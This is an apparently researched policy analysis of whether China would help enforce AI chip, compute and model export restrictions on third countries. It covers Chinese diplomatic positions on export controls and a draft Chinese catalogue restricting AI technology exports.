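# Would China help enforce AI supply restrictions against other countries?

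## What would helping to enforce AI supply restrictions involve?

An AI supply restriction is a rule that limits who can obtain the chips, chipmaking tools, computing services or models needed for advanced artificial intelligence. The United States has imposed such rules since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. Under an agreement between the two countries to limit dangerous AI, China would instead help enforce restrictions on third countries, meaning any state other than these two. How much the agreement could achieve would depend on what those countries need, who else sells it, and how far Beijing would go to stop the sales.

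States usually restrict supply through export controls, laws that ban the export of certain goods or technology or require a licence for it. Officials publish a list of controlled items, often defined by technical performance. An exporter applying for a licence names the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant or refuse it. American controls are also extraterritorial, meaning that they apply to trade between other countries. For example, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need a US licence before it goes to a buyer in a third country.

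### What a country needs, and who sells it

The scarcest item is the AI accelerator, a chip built for training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates Nvidia's 2026 volume at 5.9 million accelerators and that of Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, at 1.5 million. The gap in computing power is wider because Huawei's Ascend accelerators are much weaker. In equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Epoch's totals are 23 million for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei.

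Neither company makes its chips alone. An accelerator consists of a processor with very fine circuitry, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Two or three companies dominate the memory, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips and concludes that governments could monitor the supply fairly easily.

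China has a second, smaller supply chain that lacks ASML's best machines. The think-tank overview *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (CEIAS, 2026) places Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC and the leading Chinese memory maker three to four years behind its foreign rivals.

A country that cannot buy accelerators can rent access to them instead. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All except Meta run large rental businesses. Chinese companies owned about 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Huawei began renting its newest hardware, Ascend 950 clusters, to overseas customers only on November 30, 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing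 service to overseas markets* (2026).

The AI supply also includes models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers learned in training, on its own servers and sells access, which it can cut off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The leading American laboratories mostly sell closed models, while most Chinese ones publish their weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

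### Why a two-country agreement leaks

Refusing to sell AI chips to a country only works if it cannot buy them elsewhere. If the United States and its allies refuse and Huawei then sells to the country, Huawei is backfilling, which means selling a buyer what another supplier has refused to sell. The buyer gets weaker chips, and the American company loses a customer, which gives the company a strong reason to lobby against the next refusal. Even if Huawei also refuses, a trader may resell chips bought for another stated purpose, or a data centre in a neighbouring country may rent its machines to the buyer.

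The US already faces this problem with China as the buyer. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. The government cited the risk of diversion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule covers chips bound for any data centre in the world that sells significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The US export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting round existing limits through third-country data centres.

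Malaysia, one of the five, was already looking at another supplier. Its government was considering Huawei's accelerators for a $494 million national AI project, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026).

Licensing alone does not show where a chip ends up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three abilities that the American controls depend on: checking the user after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and preventing restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing. The controls themselves provide none of them.

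Open weights are harder to restrict because there is no shipment to stop. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. Copies sit on private machines that the developer cannot see. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that enough fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen data, can undo the built-in safeguards in any model. A restriction on models can therefore affect only those that developers have not yet published. The United States has no working precedent to offer. It wrote an export control on certain model weights in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and deleted it in the November 2026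 rule.

### Four degrees of Chinese help

"Help" could mean anything from staying out of the way to coercing other governments. This section separates four degrees of help, since Beijing might well offer one and refuse the next.

The least demanding form of help is **not backfilling**, which means not selling a restricted country replacements for the chips it can no longer buy elsewhere. Beijing would privately tell Huawei and other large suppliers to leave certain orders alone. It could do this without a new law or an announcement, and could later deny or reverse it. China would lose those sales and probably some later ones, because a country that builds its software around Ascend chips will tend to buy more of them. I expect that loss to be small for now.

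Chinese buyers want more accelerators than Chinese factories can make, so Huawei can find buyers at home for the chips it does not sell abroad. Giving up exports will cost more as output grows.

Under **matching controls**, China would require its own licences for the same goods, at similar thresholds, and the rules would bind every Chinese seller, including cloud companies and smaller chip designers. Beijing has already drafted controls on AI technology for its own reasons, so it would have a starting point. But because the rules would be public, the governments they shut out would know to blame China. If the rules covered model weights, they would also interfere with how Chinese laboratories compete. Luong describes a loop in which free models attract users, their use speeds up improvement, and the improved models attract more users.

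**Policing** means making those rules hold: inspecting cargo, checking who rents computing power, and prosecuting resellers who hide behind shell companies. Paying inspectors would be a smaller burden for China than losing smuggled chips, since much of the illicit trade runs towards China and serves Chinese companies. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into the country in 2024, and concludes that Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts for its own accelerators. Beijing could try to police only the outbound trade, but the inbound and outbound trades share some traders, ports and paperwork, and Washington would presumably ask about both.

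The most demanding degree of help is **pressing third countries**. Beijing would use leverage such as minerals, older chips, loans or market access to make other governments stop reselling or accept limits themselves. This would use up influence that Beijing would rather keep for its own disputes, and give the targeted countries a reason to find other suppliers. China would also be coercing developing countries on behalf of an arrangement with the United States.

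Beijing would not have to take these steps in order. It could privately pressure one neighbour without having any export rule, though it would have trouble persuading a government to stop sales that Chinese companies were still making.

### A refused buyer

A country might try to buy 100,000 Nvidia accelerators and be refused by every supplier aligned with the United States. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the average computing power of each company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei Ascend to 0.59. The refused order would therefore have provided about 390,000 H100-equivalents.

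Assume that Huawei would sell the country 100,000 Ascends, and that smaller Chinese designers and Chinese cloud companies could supply the equivalent of 20,000 more. Assume also that traders in China can get 5,000 Nvidia chips, and that Chinese policing would stop four-fifths of them. Traders and data centres elsewhere can get another 5,000, and Chinese pressure on other governments would halve that number. Each row below adds one degree of help to the row above it.

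| Chinese help | What the buyer can still obtain | H100-equivalents | Share of the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 Ascends, bought or rented; 10,000 Nvidia chips | 109,000 | 28% |
| Not backfilling | 20,000 Ascends, bought or rented; 10,000 Nvidia chips | 51,000 | 13% |
| Matching controls | 10,000 Nvidia chips | 39,000 | 10% |
| Policing | 6,000 Nvidia chips | 23,000 | 6% |
| Pressing third countries | 3,500 Nvidia chips | 14,000 | 3.5% |

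Even if China doesn't help enforce the restrictions, the buyer gets little more than a quarter of what it wanted. To replace the whole order, it would need about 660,000 Ascend chips, or 44% of Huawei's output for the year. Those would cost about $13 billion at the $20,000 each that Epoch assumes for Huawei's best current model, compared with $4 billion for the Nvidia chips at $40,000 each. The real gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of the hardware.

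The largest drop in the table comes from the easiest form of help, not backfilling. This assumes that Huawei has 100,000 chips to spare. If it could spare only 20,000, not backfilling would remove 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 59,000, and the traders would matter more than Huawei. The table also leaves out Ascends that would be smuggled once legal sales needed a licence, so matching controls without policing would reduce supply by less than the table shows.

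Even with full Chinese help, the bottom row of the table leaves this country enough chips to build a capable model, though far too few for the largest training runs. Luong gives the training computation of Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship model of 2025, as 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the buyer keeps its machines 40% busy, 14,000 of them could repeat that computation in about a month, provided the buyer managed to gather them in one place. In every row, the country can also still download the models that Chinese laboratories have already published.

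### States and non-state groups

Several proposals would restrict sales to states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would withhold large quantities of top accelerators from countries that had not passed inspection. Its main target is China, so treating China as an enforcer is a large departure from existing thinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also raises the possibility of barring countries outside its proposed treaty from renting chips or using models remotely. Such schemes depend on large computing clusters being hard to hide. A hundred thousand accelerators fill large buildings and draw well over 100 megawatts.

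Criminals and terrorists need far fewer chips. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on eight of Huawei's 144-gigabyte accelerators, which would cost perhaps $160,000, and a group could rent computing power instead of buying chips. Tse and colleagues argue that mostly well-resourced actors pose a risk of misuse, because running and modifying the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill. That probably rules out most lone individuals, but a well-funded criminal organisation could afford eight accelerators. Limits on bulk chip sales would not stop such a group. Identity checks on cloud customers might, as might a developer's decision not to publish the weights of its most dangerous models.

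Refusing to supply AI to a state is politically harder for Beijing than refusing a criminal group, because it means siding against a government that China may have spent years courting. Refusing a criminal group offends few governments, and the government of the territory where the group operates may welcome the help. China can't treat the two differently when a model's weights are open, because a laboratory cannot publish a model for developing countries and withhold it from criminals. A ban on publication, even one aimed at terrorists, would deny the model to everyone who had hoped to download it.

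## What does Beijing say about export controls and developing countries' access to AI?

In public, China argues for wider access to AI. Its leaders tell developing countries that they have a right to advanced technology and that the United States abuses export controls to deny it to them. If Beijing helped keep chips or models from a third country, it would have to reconcile that with what it has told developing countries for years.

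Beijing sets out its position mainly in four texts: a 2023 statement of principles, a 2025 action plan, a 2025 white paper on arms control and a 2026 speech by President Xi Jinping. China has also persuaded the UN General Assembly to pass a resolution on peaceful uses of technology four times. None of these texts rejects export controls outright, and their exceptions give Beijing considerable flexibility.

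### Equal rights and open source

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement of principles, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, in October 2023, a year after Washington first restricted chip sales to China. The ministry says all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Beijing opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Chinese diplomats use the second phrase for sanctions and export controls that a government imposes without UN approval. Beijing also wants AI technologies to be public, on open-source terms.

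The same document calls for joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. The ministry does not explain how governments could prevent such misuse when anyone can download an open-source model.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points deal more with practical access. The plan urges governments to build data centres and computing power faster, agree on a common standard for computing power, and help the Global South (developing countries) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". On open source, it proposes cross-border developer communities, secure platforms and shared technical documentation.

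A separate point in the plan covers capacity building: training, equipment and technology that help developing countries build and use AI. Under the plan, leading AI countries should work with them on infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, run courses and assemble datasets. They should also hold events to match suppliers with buyers, so some of this help would also promote sales. The plan sets no quantities, deadlines or budgets.

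The plan also does not mention export controls. The closest it comes is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Unlike the 2023 text, it asks only for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", and it does not define "non-sensitive". A government could classify a dangerous model's weights or the best accelerators as sensitive and still claim to follow the plan. The plan also recommends traceability systems for AI services to prevent misuse, and checks on who rents computing power would fit that recommendation.

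### Training places, regional centres and a new organisation

A year later, Xi opened the same conference in person. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, made three concrete offers:

- China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years.
- It will develop AI application centres with six regional and political groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
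- It will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

The training offer is 1,000 places a year for the entire developing world. By China's count, foreigners have attended its courses on civilian nuclear energy more than 6,000 times. The speech contained no pledge of accelerators or computing time. But a separate plan that several government departments issued the same day lists better access to computing power among its eight areas of work, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

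Beijing could therefore keep all three of Xi's promises while withholding accelerators from a particular country. Courses and weather warnings need little hardware, and the regional centres focus on applications, which need far less computing power than training large models. A restriction would embarrass China mainly because of what Xi said alongside the offers. He asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, and warned against a "new historical injustice".

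Beijing's most durable commitment may be the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, the day before the speech. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the organization's purpose broadly as international cooperation, global governance, and the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. The ministry did not announce any duty for members to supply each other with chips or models.

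Several of the organisation's founding members could be subject to restrictions. Russia already faces Western export controls on electronics because of its war in Ukraine. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would make it an obvious candidate for any list of countries that should not have the most capable AI. Indonesia is one of the five countries for which American exporters have needed a licence since November. If China, which hosts the organisation, agreed to withhold AI supplies from any of these countries, it would be acting against a founding member.

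Beijing also wants more members. In *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the conference from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it has momentum. Publicly restricting one member would make it harder to recruit others.

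### The peaceful uses resolution

The phrase "peaceful uses" comes from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology. In October 2021 China introduced a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution applies the language of this right to a much wider range of technologies.

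In the 2024 version of its resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, the UN General Assembly recognises an "inalienable right" of all states to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Both phrases come from the treaty. The Assembly also expresses concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports, especially to developing countries. In the operative part, it urges governments to promote cooperation and to drop restrictions incompatible with their obligations.

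General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one has large exceptions. It applies "without prejudice" to non-proliferation obligations, and it warns that countries should not abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation. A supply restriction that implemented an international agreement could be consistent with the resolution.

The resolution also differs from the nuclear treaty, which ties access to a promise and to inspections. The resolution asserts a right to technology in general and requires no new promise from the buyer. An agreement on dangerous AI could fill that gap by setting out what a country must accept before it buys large numbers of accelerators, as the proposed Secure Chips Agreement would.

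Support for the resolution has grown while opposition has stayed the same. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) records the first vote in the full Assembly as 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, so more countries opposed it or abstained than supported it. In 2024 the Assembly adopted it by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024*. The official Chinese description, an "overwhelming majority", overstates the support of about 58% of the countries that took part.

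At the committee stage in 2024, the United States, almost all of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia voted against the text. Russia and Pakistan co-sponsored it. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries that the new American licensing rule singles out, all voted in favour.

But their support had limits. When the committee voted separately on the paragraph about undue export restrictions, Brazil and Singapore abstained. India voted against the paragraph and then abstained on the whole resolution. These governments want access to technology, but some avoid endorsing the sharpest part of China's complaint, perhaps because they also want to keep buying from American companies.

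The 2024 text does not mention AI, but Chinese officials have since linked the resolution to it. The Assembly adopted the resolution for the fourth time on December 4, 2026, Beijing time. The ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented it as a response to the rapid development of AI and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 万 and 曹 (2026) also quote Guo attacking the abuse of export controls and a "technology iron curtain". A month earlier, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had called carrying out the resolution a priority of Xi's Global Security Initiative, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

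Beijing renewed its case against export controls weeks after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, which is awkward timing for anyone hoping for a joint restriction.

### Which controls Beijing accepts

Beijing's fullest statement on export controls is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025. It accuses "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries "in the name of nonproliferation". In the chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI, the government refuses to let rules written by "certain country blocs" replace universally accepted norms or serve as an excuse for sanctions.

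Elsewhere in the white paper, the government describes its own controls with some pride, citing its Export Control Law and the 2024 regulations on dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rules for arms sales closely resemble the American approach to chips. China sells weapons only to sovereign states, requires certificates that name the end user and end use, and makes buyers promise not to transfer the goods without its consent. Chinese officials would therefore already have a model for the paperwork needed to restrict accelerators.

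The government also supports UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for making them, away from non-state groups. States must have export controls for this purpose. China therefore backs a binding rule that requires every country to restrict supply, including countries that had no vote on it.

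China also takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on conditions for nuclear exports. It only "maintains contacts" with three similar groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use technology.

| Control | Who makes the rules | Whom it restricts | Beijing's stated position |
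|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | The UN Security Council, where China has a veto | Non-state groups | Supports it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | States that negotiated it in the 1960s, without Beijing | Every member except five nuclear powers, one of them China | Supports it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Supplier governments, including China since 2004 | Mainly countries without full nuclear inspections | Takes part |
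| Missile, chemical and Wassenaar groups | Supplier governments, without China | Buyers of sensitive goods | Keeps in contact; asks them not to hinder normal trade |
| American chip controls | The United States | China and a changing list of others | Opposes controls of this kind as abuse |

The table shows that Beijing does not oppose supply restrictions as such. It has been willing to adopt rules written by other governments once it had a say in how they were applied and was no longer among the targets. Opposition only to rules it did not help write comes closer to explaining its record, but does not account for the nuclear treaty. Other governments negotiated that treaty, and Beijing denounced it in the 1960s as a superpower monopoly, but China joined in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep their weapons. The Suppliers Group had also existed for decades before China entered.

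Chinese officials would answer that these controls rest on treaties or UN decisions, and that this legal basis is what matters. The white paper says agreements on proliferation should be multilateral, universal and "nondiscriminatory". By that standard, the Suppliers Group was an odd choice for China to join, because its membership is selective and it decides what outsiders may buy. The government addresses this by judging the group's work against the nearly universal Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty gives five states rights that it denies to all others, so China's idea of "nondiscriminatory" evidently allows some inequality.

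AI has no such treaty, so Beijing could accurately say that no agreed rule yet defines which accelerators or models a country should not have. On military AI, the white paper does say that China takes "necessary measures to mitigate proliferation risks". This is the closest any of the official texts comes to a supply restriction on AI, but it is one clause in a passage about China's own armed forces and doesn't specify a technology or recipient.

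The exceptions fit restrictions on non-state groups more easily than restrictions on states. Under the 2023 initiative, governments should prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and Resolution 1540 is a model for a binding rule. To justify restricting a state, Beijing would have to argue that the buyer's purpose was not peaceful. That argument is plausible for an army's targeting system but much harder to make for a national data centre shared by hospitals, universities and a ministry of defence.

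### The charge of hegemony

In Chinese diplomacy, "hegemony" means a great power's domination of weaker countries. The white paper lists hegemonism among the severe threats to the post-war order. It attributes much of the damage to "a certain country", identifiable as the United States from the paper's list of missile treaties that country abandoned. China also promises in the paper never to seek hegemony itself.

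A joint restriction would give developing countries reason to make this charge against Beijing, because the governments of the two countries with most of the leading AI companies would be deciding how much AI everyone else may have. China once accused Washington and Moscow of the same thing over nuclear weapons, and the white paper still justifies the Chinese bomb as a way to break a nuclear monopoly. Officials in Islamabad or Jakarta could easily reuse that argument. Xi told the Shanghai audience that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but those officials are unlikely to be satisfied with an arrangement between China and the United States.

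The charge would do Beijing the least damage if China only limited Huawei's sales, since it could blame a chip shortage, which would be partly true. Pressuring other governments to accept limits would be the hardest to defend, because the white paper explicitly condemns "political coercion".

A UN mandate would weaken the charge, and the white paper rejects attempts to replace the UN as the forum for arms control. But a binding mandate has to come from the Security Council, where Russia holds a veto. Russia might accept a rule against terrorists or a restriction on a small, isolated state, but would presumably block one that could apply to itself. No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but such a resolution could give a restriction only political support.

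Washington is also reluctant to have AI rules set at the UN, the forum that would give Beijing the best cover for cooperating with the United States. On November 25, 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

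Beijing might be more willing to support restrictions if they were justified as a way to stop people from losing control of AI systems. Xi objected to placing one country's security above that of others, and this objection applies to restrictions meant to preserve an American lead. Restrictions meant to prevent loss of control would protect every country, including those that could not buy the chips. Xi himself asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" in his speech.

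In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it reflects the same worry Western safety researchers have, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real shift towards safety as Chinese models approach the frontier, and suggests that safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests begin to overlap. Even if Lu is right, the two governments could still disagree about which countries should be denied chips.

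### Principle or competition for influence

One reading is that China means what it says. It was a target of technology controls for decades and knows how they harm a poorer country. It introduced the peaceful uses resolution a year before the American chip controls of October 2022, so it cannot have invented the argument in response to them, although Washington had been restricting sales to Huawei since 2019. It has repeated the argument in much the same form ever since. It also draws a coherent distinction between controls on weapons of mass destruction under treaties and UN decisions, which it accepts, and controls that one government imposes to keep an economic lead, which it rejects.

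Xi's endorsement of open source gives this reading some further support. Schaefer points out that Chinese companies have good reasons to stop publishing their best work, because training costs keep rising and more powerful models are riskier to release. If the commitment to access were only talk, Xi's speech would have been a convenient moment to soften it.

Schaefer herself, however, describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. She sees the new organisation in Shanghai as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese products. Beijing is betting that governments that cannot afford the best American models and had no part in writing the existing rules will welcome an alternative.

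On this second reading, the campaign against export controls is another way for Beijing to compete with Washington. The first vote on the resolution, in November 2021, came weeks after the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines. Huang's report on the vote in the *South China Morning Post* included an observer's description of that deal as a typical "non-peaceful military exchange". The white paper does not define "abuse" of export controls, so Beijing can apply the word to American measures and never to its own.

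Developing countries may not care much about Beijing's motive. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that offers of protection from exclusion matter to any country without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of the world. She also expects China to put its political preferences ahead of its promises when the two conflict. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to avoid depending on Chinese ones. Beijing would be unlikely to support that project, even though it talks of respecting other cultures in AI.

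If Beijing is acting on principle, it would refuse to restrict a peaceful buyer even if Washington offered a lot in return, and would insist on a treaty open to everyone. If it is competing for influence, it would weigh Washington's offer against the goodwill it stood to lose, and would prefer to help in secret. The record in the table fits the second reading somewhat better, since Beijing's objections to nuclear controls faded as its own position in the nuclear regime improved. But Beijing may still believe in the principle, since it has kept calling for peaceful uses from inside that regime, and a government can bargain over restrictions it sincerely dislikes.

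A better test would be a case in which China itself has technology that developing countries want and a reason to withhold it. Such a case may soon arise, as Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing is considering limits on access to Chinese open-source models. She cannot tell whether the motive is concern that the models are dangerous or that Chinese know-how will leak.

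## Why is China restricting its own AI exports?

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs the country's export controls, published a draft of the limits on Chinese models that Arcesati had read about. The draft would ban the export of some AI technologies and require licences for others. Most of it looks designed to keep Chinese know-how away from foreign competitors, though MOFCOM's stated aim of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is probably part of the reason too.

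China's motive affects whether it would join the United States in restricting AI supply to other countries. If Beijing fears what others might do with advanced AI, it has a reason to keep it from third countries, but if it mainly fears losing its technology to foreign rivals, it has little reason to refuse a poorer country with almost no AI industry.

### From private talks to a public draft

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that MOFCOM had met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other major AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released, according to Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026). Officials also raised the idea of making leaks or theft of such technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups.

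The proposals were tiered, with simple licences for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls on China. MOFCOM also wanted harsher criminal penalties for distillation, or training one model on another's outputs.

Later in July the *Financial Times* reported a wider set of ideas, summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the best Chinese models but still let them use the models online. They also asked companies whether foreign firms such as TSMC and Qualcomm should be barred from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. Trade officials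 were asking companies how to limit open source in the same month that Xi endorsed it in Shanghai. People in the industry warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese companies lose foreign users.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled technologies in Announcement No. 48: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until November 15 to comment. By early December the Ministry of Commerce had apparently not issued a final list.

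One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on October 16. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even for deals already in progress. They must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Each company decides for itself whether the draft covers its technology.

Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. The account said both had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026). Neither company immediately answered requests for comment. MiniMax's registration covers some recent and some forthcoming models, according to the Chinese financial news report *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*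 (财联社, 2026).

Foreign coverage, such as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), described this as state approval, but the announcement requires only registration and doesn't mention an approval step. Either the coverage was imprecise or officials are already vetting exports in practice. Two well-known companies completed the process in under a week, but that is little evidence of how MOFCOM would handle a model that worried it.

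The publicity was clearly meant to reassure. The account asked whether the draft marked a turn away from openness and answered that the draft's core purpose was to draw boundaries, as quoted in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). It also pointed out that MOFCOM had said more about what it would not control than about what it would, which is a fair description of the ministry's answers to reporters.

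### Prohibited, restricted and free

The list is called the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, and China has kept it since 2001. It has always covered more than computing. In July 2025, for example, officials removed traditional Chinese building techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes.

MOFCOM's explanation of that 2025 revision sets out the three classes of technology. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export all others without a licence, but must register the contract. Of the 40 proposed additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

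For an AI company, the draft comes down to four questions:

1. **Is the technology already public?** If someone has released it as open source or published it in an academic paper, the new controls do not apply.
2. **Is it prohibited?** The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive tier in China's data laws. It would also cover agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and AI that generates and mutates malicious code.
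3. **Is it restricted?** This class includes large models trained on "important data", the next tier down, whatever their size. It also includes any large model that passes one of three thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. Powerful agents, AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, some AI chip designs and the fast links inside large computing clusters are on the list as well.
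4. **Does the export qualify for an easier licence?** For several kinds of export, MOFCOM would grant the licence automatically.

Most existing models fall below the thresholds. Qwen3-Max used about a seventh of the computation that would trigger a licence requirement, and Kimi K2 has half the parameters that would, although either could still need a licence because of its training data or ranking. But the newest flagships, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, exceed the parameter threshold, with more than 2 trillion each (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026).

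The catalogue does not cover products made with the listed technologies, apart from some solar equipment. Huawei would need a licence to transfer certain chip designs to a foreign company, but the catalogue would not stop it from selling that company finished accelerators.

### A model, an online service and a computing centre

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model with 3 trillion parameters, using no sensitive data, and wants to publish the weights. It needs a licence because the model is not yet public and is large enough to be restricted. But MOFCOM promises automatic licensing for some exports, including open-source releases. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that these exports could "basically" go out as soon as the company had filed. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the laboratory only has to register.

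Once the weights are online, the technology is public and the controls no longer apply to it. MOFCOM can therefore intervene only before publication, and it has promised to do so sparingly. The registration form also suits a contract better than a download, since it has fields for a recipient and a destination.

The laboratory might instead keep the weights and sell access to the model from servers in China. It would then need no licence under the catalogue, because MOFCOM asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and a customer who sends questions and gets answers does not receive the technology. This exclusion from licensing covers access through an API (a connection between the customer's software and the model), apps, websites and other online software. It also covers light versions that run on a customer's own device.

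This is close to the opposite of the recent American approach. Washington's November rule regulates who uses a chip, while MOFCOM's draft regulates who holds the model. Under the draft, a government that could not obtain the weights could still use the model unless the company or the state cut off its access by some other means.

Online access doesn't fully protect the know-how either, since a competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. That may be why the July talks covered criminal penalties for distillation.

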